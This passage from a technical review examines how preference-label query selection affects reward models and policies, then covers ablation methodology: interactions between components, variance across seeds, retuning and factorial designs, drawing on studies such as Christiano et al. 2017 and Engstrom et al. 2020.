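In those experiments, the team kept the half of the prompts with the highest preference variance and trained on the best and worst responses to each. They compared this with training on a random half, using two language models and two sets of prompts. On AlpacaEval 2, the selected half scored 0.2 to 3.4 points higher after a correction for response length. Before that correction, it also beat prompts chosen for the largest gap between any two responses by 1 to 2 points, with reward models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The gains are modest, and the published tables don't show how much the scores vary between runs.

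A policy trained on only the top tenth of the prompts in UltraFeedback, a large public dataset of prompts and ranked responses, reached a length-corrected win rate of 34.3%, compared with 32.5% for one trained on the whole dataset. But the team didn't train on a random tenth, so a dataset of that size may have been enough however the prompts were chosen. The result is also weak evidence about saving human effort, because the labels may not have come from people. Guo and colleagues describe them as human annotations, whereas *ActiveUltraFeedback* describes them as scores from a judge model.

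### Estimating a reward or training a policy

Whether it is better to compare responses with nearly equal rewards or very different ones depends on what the labels are for. Suppose a judge follows the Bradley-Terry model, and consider one pair of responses whose true rewards differ by 0.2 and another whose true rewards differ by 3. Let $p$ be the probability that the judge picks the better response in a pair.

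| | Gap of 0.2 | Gap of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability $p$ | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| Information about the reward, $p(1-p)$ | 0.248 | 0.045 |
| Expected improvement in the policy, gap × $(2p-1)$ | 0.020 | 2.7 |

The information figures are based on the assumption that the two pairs' features differ by the same amount, in directions that leave the gap unchanged. By this measure, a label on the near-tie is more than five times as informative as one on the pair with the large gap. The last row is based on the assumption that training on a label moves a small, fixed amount of probability from the losing response to the winning one. The average reward then changes by that amount times the gap, rising if the judge was right and falling if not. By this measure, a label on the pair with the large gap is about 136 times as useful.

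Mistakes on near-ties also do little harm to a policy. The number of labels needed to find the better of two responses is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the gap between them, so a gap of 0.01 requires about 100 times as many labels as a gap of 0.1. Yet choosing the worse response loses only 0.01. Zhao and Jun's guarantee counts an error on that pair the same as any other, which is appropriate when the goal is an accurate classifier of preferences. They leave open how a reward model trained this way affects the policy.

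*ActiveUltraFeedback* provides the most direct evidence because it used the same data to train both reward models and policies. InfoMax, which chooses uncertain pairs, produced slightly better reward models than random selection but much worse policies. DeltaQwen produced the best policies and by far the worst reward models. Both results fit the calculation well.

Other results in the same study fit this calculation less well. MaxMin had the largest gaps but still produced better reward models than InfoMax. DTS had the second-smallest average gap but produced a worse reward model than random pairs. The calculation holds the difference in features constant, but in practice that difference varies. An excellent response and a terrible one usually differ in many ways, so a label on them can be informative even if the outcome is predictable, while two excellent responses may differ in little that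 matters. DeltaQwen's poor result probably has a separate cause. All its pairs come from the same two models, so a reward model might learn to recognise the larger model's style.

The negative result from Oh and colleagues is harder to reconcile with a simple rule that large gaps are good for policies, because their method also looked for large margins and trained a policy directly. But the two studies used different models to measure the gap. *ActiveUltraFeedback* used a separate reward model to find gaps that the policy hadn't yet learned, and DPO began with every implicit margin at zero. Oh and colleagues used the policy's own margins, which grow as it learns, so a pair with a large margin is often one that the policy already gets right.

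The studies differ in several other ways that could affect the outcome.

| Study | Candidate responses | Source of labels | Amount of data | Outcome measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oh and colleagues | The current policy's own | Reward models and GPT-5 | 10,000 examples per task | Same judge's win rate; general ability |
| *ActiveUltraFeedback* | One from each of 30 models | Qwen3-235B | About 60,000 pairs in the main tests | Policy and reward-model benchmarks |
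| Zhao and Jun | A fixed set of human-labelled pairs | Stored human labels | Batches of 50 pairs | Accuracy on held-out pairs; best of eight responses |
| Guo and colleagues | Five from the starting policy | A reward model, or existing labels | Half or a tenth of the prompts | Chat benchmarks |
| Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos | 100 simulated items | A random program | 500 to 20,000 comparisons | Correlation with true values |

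How much a selection rule can gain depends on the pool of candidate responses. In a pool from one policy, most responses are of similar quality, so a rule that selects pairs by their quality gap has few useful pairs to choose from. When the pool comes from 30 models of very different sizes, a random pair often misses the best contrast, and a good rule can gain much more. Differences between the pools may explain as much of the disagreement between the two 2026 studies as differences between the rules. The large saving in *ActiveUltraFeedback* might also shrink if the only candidates were fresh responses from the policy in training, which give online collection its advantages.

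Zhao and Jun's best-of-eight test comes closest to linking labels on near-ties with better output. They used each reward model to choose among eight responses from another language model, and two larger reward models scored the choices. Reward heads trained with their rule chose higher-scoring responses than heads trained with any of the other methods, though some confidence intervals included zero. This shows that labels on unresolved pairs can improve a reward model enough to change which response it selects. But selecting among eight ordinary responses puts much less optimization pressure on a reward model than training a policy against it.

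Only Zhao and Jun used labels that certainly came from people, and those were stored answers to pairs that others had chosen. The source of the labels matters most for near-ties. If a judge model scores lists 0.3 points too high, it will pick a list over any better response that leads by less than 0.3, though it will still get a pair with a gap of 3 right. Asking the same judge again would repeat the mistake. Human labellers have biases too, but they also disagree with each other, so asking several of them about a near-tie can average out individual differences in taste, although this requires more labels for each pair.

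## What removing a component can and cannot show

Much of the evidence about which parts of these systems matter comes from removing a part and training again. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide to experimental statistics, calls this a leave-one-out design and takes the gap between the full and reduced systems as the component's contribution. For component $i$, the gap is

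$$\Delta_i = \mathbb{E}[Y(\text{full},\theta)] - \mathbb{E}[Y(\text{full without } i,\theta)],$$

where $Y$ is the performance of one training run and the expectation averages over random seeds, the numbers that fix a run's random choices. Everything else goes into $\theta$: the learning rates, the task, the number of labels and their source. The gap is therefore the loss from deleting one part of one system while all other settings stay as the researchers chose them for the full system. Someone who already runs that system can use this number directly. Someone deciding whether to add the part to a different system needs further evidence.

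Removing a component often means replacing it, although *AblationBench* (2025), a benchmark for planning ablations, lists removal and replacement as separate actions. An experiment that removes disagreement-based query selection still needs another way to choose queries, so the measured value of disagreement selection depends on how good the substitute is.

### Two components that do the same job

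Suppose a system has two components, A and B, and scores as follows with and without them.

| | Without B | With B |
|---|---|---|
| Without A | 50 | 90 |
| With A | 90 | 95 |

Removing either component from the full system lowers the score by 5 points, which could suggest that both are minor, but removing both lowers it by 45. Adding them one at a time to the bare system is misleading in the opposite direction, because each adds 40 points alone, which could suggest a combined gain of 80 instead of 45.

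The main effect of a component is its average effect over both settings of the other. For A this is $(40+5)/2 = 22.5$, and B has the same value, so the two main effects add up to the full 45. The interaction measures how much one component changes the value of the other. *CONCORD-Rec* (2026), a study of recommendation systems, writes it as a difference of differences:

$$M_{11} - M_{10} - M_{01} + M_{00} = 95 - 90 - 90 + 50 = -35.$$

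A adds 35 fewer points when B is present. The interaction is positive when components depend on each other. For example, if the system scored 50 with neither component, 50 with either alone and 95 with both, removing either one from the full system would lower the score by 45 points, and the two drops would add up to twice the total gain.

A leave-one-out ablation measures only the full system's score of 95 and the score of 90 after removing either component. Those scores would be the same if the system scored 85 without both components, in which case the two would not interact and would together add only 10 points. In the 2017 study, averaging three networks and penalising large weights could overlap, since both limit the damage from overfitting a few hundred labels, but none of the six altered versions removed both.

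The gains from different components can overlap substantially. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) measured how much computation various improvements to language models save. Multiplying the separate savings predicted a 21.7-fold reduction, but combining the improvements produced a 7.9-fold reduction.

Whether two components interact also depends on the scale. If the score were 10 with neither component, 20 with either one alone and 40 with both, the interaction would be +10 points. On a logarithmic scale there would be no interaction, because each component would double the score whether or not the other was present.

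### The missing arm in the 2017 study

Christiano and colleagues' "no ensemble" version removed both query selection and averaging. The table compares it with the other versions, using invented scores.

| How queries are chosen | Reward from one network | Reward from three networks |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 70 ("no ensemble") | 80 ("random queries") |
| By disagreement among three networks | not tested | 80 (full system) |

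If the scores are compared in order, from the full system to "random queries" to "no ensemble", removing selection doesn't lower the score and removing averaging lowers it by 10 points. A reader could naturally conclude that averaging matters and selection doesn't.

The missing version would use three networks to choose queries and one to supply the reward. If it scored 80, selection would add 10 points with a single network, and averaging would add nothing once the queries were well chosen. If it scored 60, selection would do harm with a single network, and averaging would offset the harm. Both results are plausible, because selected queries might correct a single network's worst errors, or they might fill its training data with unusual movements and make its rewards more erratic. The three tested versions can't distinguish these cases.

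Testing an ensemble that only chooses queries needs little new code. For a clean comparison, the network that supplies the reward should be trained the same way as the one in the "no ensemble" version. The result would also be useful, because Ibarz and colleagues rejected the ensemble partly for being slow, and an ensemble that only chooses queries has to score the candidate pairs but not every step the policy learns from.

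### Single frames change more than the context

The version with one-step clips has a similar problem. In 700 comparisons, the usual robot clips of 15 to 60 steps cover 21,000 to 84,000 steps of behaviour, while single steps cover 1,400. Using single steps also removes context, since a still image of a robot in mid-stride doesn't show whether it is about to fall.

Two further arms would help to separate these effects for 30-step clips:

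- **Single steps with 21,000 labels.** This matches the amount of behaviour but gives the reward model 30 times as many answers.
- **Thirty scattered steps per item.** A program draws 30 steps from unrelated moments, adds up their rewards and compares the totals. This keeps the number of labels and the amount of behaviour, but removes continuity.

In the 2017 test, a program supplied the labels and the robot reward model scored each step separately. The advantage of clips therefore probably came from the amount of behaviour each label covered, not from context.

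### Differences between runs

Two runs of the same system with different random seeds can end with very different scores. Let $s$ be the standard deviation between runs. If scores are normally distributed and both versions vary equally, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between two averages of $n$ runs is

$$\text{difference} \pm t_{2n-2}\, s\sqrt{2/n},$$

where $t_{2n-2}$ is the critical value of Student's $t$ distribution, which allows for having to estimate $s$ from the same runs.

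| Runs per version | Interval |
|---|---|
| 3 | ± 2.27$s$ |
| 5 | ± 1.46$s$ |
| 10 | ± 0.94$s$ |
| 20 | ± 0.64$s$ |
| 30 | ± 0.52$s$ |

The 2017 ablations used five runs on the robot tasks and normally three on Atari. If the standard deviation on a game is 20% of the score, three runs per version give a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 45% of the score for the difference between two versions. Researchers need about 17 runs per version for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of one standard deviation, and about 64 for half a standard deviation. Three or five runs can reveal a large failure, such as that of the version without online queries, but they can easily miss a modest benefit from choosing better queries.

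In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson, Islam and colleagues tested TRPO, the algorithm that the 2017 preference study used for its robots. They trained it ten times on HalfCheetah with identical settings, split the runs into two groups of five and plotted each group's average. The curves looked like the results of two different algorithms, and a $t$-test averaged over training gave $p = 0.0016$. But ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, and the main text doesn't explain how they picked this one. The example shows that a misleading split can occur, but not how often. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) points out that every deep reinforcement learning paper Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five seeds or fewer.

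Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, measured the uncertainty more systematically. They ran five algorithms 100 times on each of 26 Atari games, then sampled smaller sets of these runs to see what a typical paper would have reported. Published scores had often been far too high or too low, and one algorithm that had looked worse than another was probably better. Comparing median scores reliably took 50 to 100 runs, but researchers usually did three to ten.

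"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" recommends combining results across tasks and reporting confidence intervals when there are only a few runs. The intervals come from a stratified bootstrap, which redraws runs with replacement within each task, recalculates the overall score, and repeats this many times to see how much the score varies. The paper also recommends the interquartile mean, which averages the scores left after dropping the top and bottom quarters, and performance profiles, which show the share of runs above each possible score. The bootstrap intervals worked well with ten runs per task but were too narrow with three.

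Even ten runs on a single task may not be enough. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives an example with a DQN agent in which several kinds of interval based on ten runs missed the true mean. Accurate bootstrap intervals required about 20 runs.

Pooling results across tasks would have made the 2017 estimates of a component's average effect more precise. With five runs on each of eight robot tasks and equal variation between runs on every task, the interval for the average difference is about ± 0.45$s$, compared with ± 1.46$s$ for one task. But the average can be near zero even if a component helps on half the tasks and harms the rest, which is a real possibility for query selection, so performance profiles and results for each task would still be necessary.

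According to Gleave and Irving's summary, selection helped on around three quarters of the 15 tasks. If selection made no difference and each task were a coin toss, it would appear to help on at least 11 tasks 6% of the time and on at least 12 tasks 2% of the time. The count is therefore slight evidence that selection helps, but it doesn't measure the size of the gains and losses.

Mixed results are also common when a study makes many comparisons. Five of the altered versions ran on all 15 tasks and one ran on the eight robot tasks, giving 83 comparisons with the full system. At the usual 5% threshold, about four comparisons would look significant even if none of the alterations had any effect. A standard correction for testing one component on eight tasks widens the five-run interval from 1.46$s$ to about 2.3$s$.

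Plots can hide this uncertainty. *LEMUR*, like many papers, reports the average of five runs with standard errors. If $s$ is the standard deviation across runs, each average has a standard error of 0.45$s$, so two error bands stop overlapping once the averages differ by 0.89$s$. But the averages must differ by 1.46$s$ for the 95% interval for their difference to exclude zero.

A wide interval that includes zero doesn't show that a component has no effect, as Agarwal and colleagues emphasise. Similarly, Ibarz and colleagues' brief report of no improvement from query selection doesn't show that it has no effect.

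Language-model training has the same problem. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained a model three times with each of two reward objectives and measured "behavioural dependence", presumably how much the model's actions depend on its stated reasoning. One objective gave +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, and the other gave +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063. The averages differ by 0.056, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −0.10 to +0.21. All six results differed from their own controls by a statistically significant amount, but those tests measured only the uncertainty within a run, so they could not show how much another run would differ.

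A larger test set reduces sampling error but not the variation between training runs. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, mentions an evaluation whose ranking changed when he expanded it from 36 samples to 500. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated the same training recipe with new seeds and found that the variation between runs was roughly twice the sampling error that papers usually report.

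### Settings chosen for the full system

Even with unlimited runs, a component can look essential because the other settings were tuned with it in place. Suppose the full system scores 95 and removing a component lowers the score to 80, but retuning the learning rate then raises it to 92. The component is worth 15 points with the original settings but only 3 after retuning.

When Henderson and colleagues varied network size, PPO's score on Hopper fell from 2,790 with two layers of 64 units to 61 with layers of 400 and 300 units. Large networks can still learn the task, since TRPO scored 2,980 with the same large policy network. PPO's updates changed the policy about 34 times as much with the large network as with the small one, measured by KL divergence, so Henderson and colleagues suggest that the large network may need a different learning rate or clipping limit.

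Christiano and colleagues apparently used the full system's policy settings for the altered versions too. A single reward network gives a noisier reward, so a policy trained on it might do better with smaller updates. Without the L2 penalty, training the reward model for fewer steps might prevent some of the overfitting. Such changes could shrink the published gaps between the full system and the altered versions.

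Labels from a program also affect what the ablation measures. When the program never errs, a component that handles errors from tired, inconsistent or biased labellers has little chance to help, and one that depends on perfect labels will look better than it would with people. More synthetic runs give a more precise estimate of a component's value with program labels, but its value with human labels may be different.

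Testing at a single label budget can be just as misleading. Suppose that a system's score after $n$ random labels is $100(1-e^{-n/300})$, and that good query selection makes each label as useful as two random ones.

| Labels | Random queries | Selected queries | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 | 68.9 | 90.3 | 21.4 |
| 700 | 90.3 | 99.1 | 8.8 |
| 1,400 | 99.1 | 100.0 | 0.9 |

Selection halves the number of labels needed at every budget, but its apparent benefit ranges from 21 points to less than one. If the standard deviation between runs is 8 points, comparing five runs with selection and five without gives a 95% interval of ±11.7 points, which would normally detect the benefit only at the smallest of these budgets. The 2017 ablation used 700 labels on the robot tasks, where the full system already performed nearly as well as training on the true reward.

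The starting system also matters, because if it is weak, a component may make up for a fault that a better implementation wouldn't have. Henderson and colleagues ran three published implementations of TRPO on HalfCheetah with the same basic network and got scores of 1,939, 834 and 205. A component that raised the weakest from 205 to 800 would look like a major advance but would still leave it below the other two unmodified implementations.

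The choice of tasks can also favour the components under test. Christiano and colleagues added several modifications because early experiments had found them helpful. If those experiments used the same tasks as the final ablations, the ablations partly repeat the tests used to choose the modifications. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* recommends designing on one set of workloads and reporting final results on another.

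### Gains credited to the wrong component

*Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) examines a case where researchers had probably credited the wrong component. PPO usually outperforms the older TRPO, and many people credited the way it limits each policy update. TRPO caps the KL divergence between successive policies, while PPO clips its objective to discourage the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one from moving far from 1.

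The standard PPO program also had nine smaller features that the PPO paper described briefly or not at all, such as rescaling rewards, gradually lowering the learning rate and starting from specially chosen network weights. Engstrom and colleagues tested both update methods with and without these kinds of features, and averaged each score over at least 80 trained agents.

| Update method and features | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
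|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, with extra features | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO, without | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO, with extra features | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO, without | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |

PPO with the features is usually compared with TRPO without them. On Walker2d, PPO scores 501 points higher in this comparison. The main effect of the update method accounts for 93 of those points, and the main effect of the features accounts for 408. On Hopper, the update method accounts for 73 points and the features for 397. On Humanoid, PPO's update scores 88 points higher than TRPO's without the features and 224 points lower with them, so which update is better depends on whether the features are used.

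The four versions differ in more than two respects. Engstrom and colleagues searched for the best combination of features for TRPO but gave PPO the standard combination. They also let TRPO's KL limit change during training, which has no exact equivalent in PPO. Some of TRPO's advantage on Humanoid may come from this extra tuning.

They then removed clipping from PPO and searched again for good settings. This version matched ordinary PPO on Humanoid, with 831 points against 806, but scored 425 points less on Walker2d. Not every task required clipping for good performance, but the paper's conclusion that PPO without clipping "often matches" standard PPO is generous.

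Scores alone can't show why a component helps, so Engstrom and colleagues measured whether clipping did what its designers intended. On Humanoid, the largest probability ratios repeatedly exceeded the clipping limit, both with and without the extra features. The KL divergence between successive policies rose throughout training without the features, but with them it peaked halfway and then fell. Some of the control over update size that people attributed to clipping apparently came from other parts of the program.

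The same caution applies to ensembles of reward models. If three networks beat one, the cause could be averaging, different queries or three times as many parameters. Comparing the ensemble with a single network of the same total size, as the T5 experiments allowed, tests whether the extra parameters are the cause.

### Testing components in combination

A full factorial experiment runs every combination of components. *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (2026) tested all eight combinations of three tools available to a theorem-writing agent. Each additional component doubles the number of combinations, so ten components require 1,024.

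A smaller design than the full factorial tests each component alone and also removes each one from the full system. *Which Mathematical Context Supports Target-Aligned Conjecture Generation?* (2026) did this for six kinds of background information given to a language model, using 13 versions instead of 64. In the example with scores of 50, 90, 90 and 95, adding the bare system would reveal the overlap. With more than two components, the design can show that some of them overlap without showing which ones.

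A fractional factorial design tests a balanced subset of the possible combinations of components. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) tested four components, R, S, X and M, using eight of the 16 possible versions. According to the paper, removing components one at a time can't separate their main effects from interactions, for example if R and S help only when combined. The eight-version design separates main effects from interactions between pairs. But it mixes the interaction between R and S with the one between X and M, so the design alone can't show which pair is responsible for an effect.

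With five components, half of the 32 combinations are enough to separate all the main effects and pairwise interactions from each other, if interactions among three or more components are negligible. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (Sengupta, 2026) used this design to test five changes to a small language model, training the 16 versions in which an even number of the changes was absent, with two seeds each.

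One change was a gate on the output of the attention layers, which he offset by making other layers narrower. On its own, the gate lowered the model's loss by 0.019 nats per token. Averaged over the 16 combinations, it raised the loss by 0.0018, which is within the noise. A team that tested the gate only on the plain model would have expected a gain that largely vanished when the gate was combined with other improvements.

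Sengupta's figures also suggest that interactions among three or more changes were not negligible, contrary to the assumption. If only main effects and pairwise interactions mattered, his published estimates would imply that adding the gate to the plain model raises the loss by about 0.001. The measured loss instead fell by 0.019, and the discrepancy is roughly four times what run-to-run noise would normally produce. Larger interactions are a likely explanation. Repeating the same 16 versions would reduce the noise but could not separate those interactions from the other effects.

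A design like this would have needed about as many runs as the robot ablations of 2017. That study used 30 runs per task on the full system and five reduced versions, not counting the version trained on true totals. If averaging, query selection, online collection, the L2 penalty and multi-step clips are treated as five separate components, sixteen combinations with two runs each take 32 runs per task. Each main effect then compares 16 runs with 16 others, and its interval is ± 0.75$s$ instead of ± 1.46$s$.

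However, the gain in precision is for main effects, which average over many poor systems, including some with single-step clips and no online labels. The half that contains the full system has no version with exactly one component missing, so the loss from removing one component from the full system has to be calculated from a main effect and four interactions. The interval for that loss is about ± 1.68$s$, slightly wider than in the original design. A team improving an existing system may prefer the leave-one-out experiment plus a few combinations it suspects will interact.

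### The cost of retuning, more runs and direct tests

Retuning multiplies the number of runs. Engstrom and colleagues tested all 16 combinations of four of PPO's extra features, and searched over learning rates for each combination with five seeds per setting. Retuning gives each version a fair chance, but the setting that scores best may owe part of its score to lucky runs. If ten settings are equally good and a team averages five runs of each, the highest average will exceed the true value by about 0.7$s$. The final comparison therefore needs new seeds, and every version should get the same amount of tuning.

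Researchers could afford more seeds for some of these experiments. At the 2017 estimate of $25 per Atari run, testing six versions of the system on seven games would cost about $3,150 with three runs per version on each game, or $21,000 with twenty. Using human labels for all 840 runs in the larger experiment would add about 4,200 hours of work, or $30,000 at the 2017 minimum wage. Researchers could use many runs with synthetic labels to find which components matter, then test only those components in a smaller experiment with human labels.

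Testing several label budgets is also useful because it lets researchers estimate how many labels a component saves. In the example above, 700 selected labels do as well as 1,400 random ones, which is easier to apply to another project than a gap of 8.8 points. Each budget needs its own set of runs. Systems like the 2017 one spread their labels over the whole of training, so the early part of a long run can't always replace a shorter run.

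Direct tests of a mechanism can take less compute because they don't always require training a new policy. Gleave and Irving checked ensemble disagreement against an oracle's measure of error. Tang and colleagues changed the order and source of stored responses to test explanations for the advantage of online training. Such tests can still measure the wrong thing. In the traffic-merging task, for example, active queries made reward models more accurate but policies worse.

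The 2017 setup would allow a similar test of query selection with no additional human labels, because a program that knows the true reward can label every candidate pair, including those the system rejects. Researchers could check whether the ensemble is wrong about the pairs with the most disagreement, and whether the policy later produces behaviour like that in those pairs. If disagreement predicts error but the policy never returns to that behaviour, the candidate pool needs to change, whereas the ensemble needs to change if disagreement doesn't predict error.
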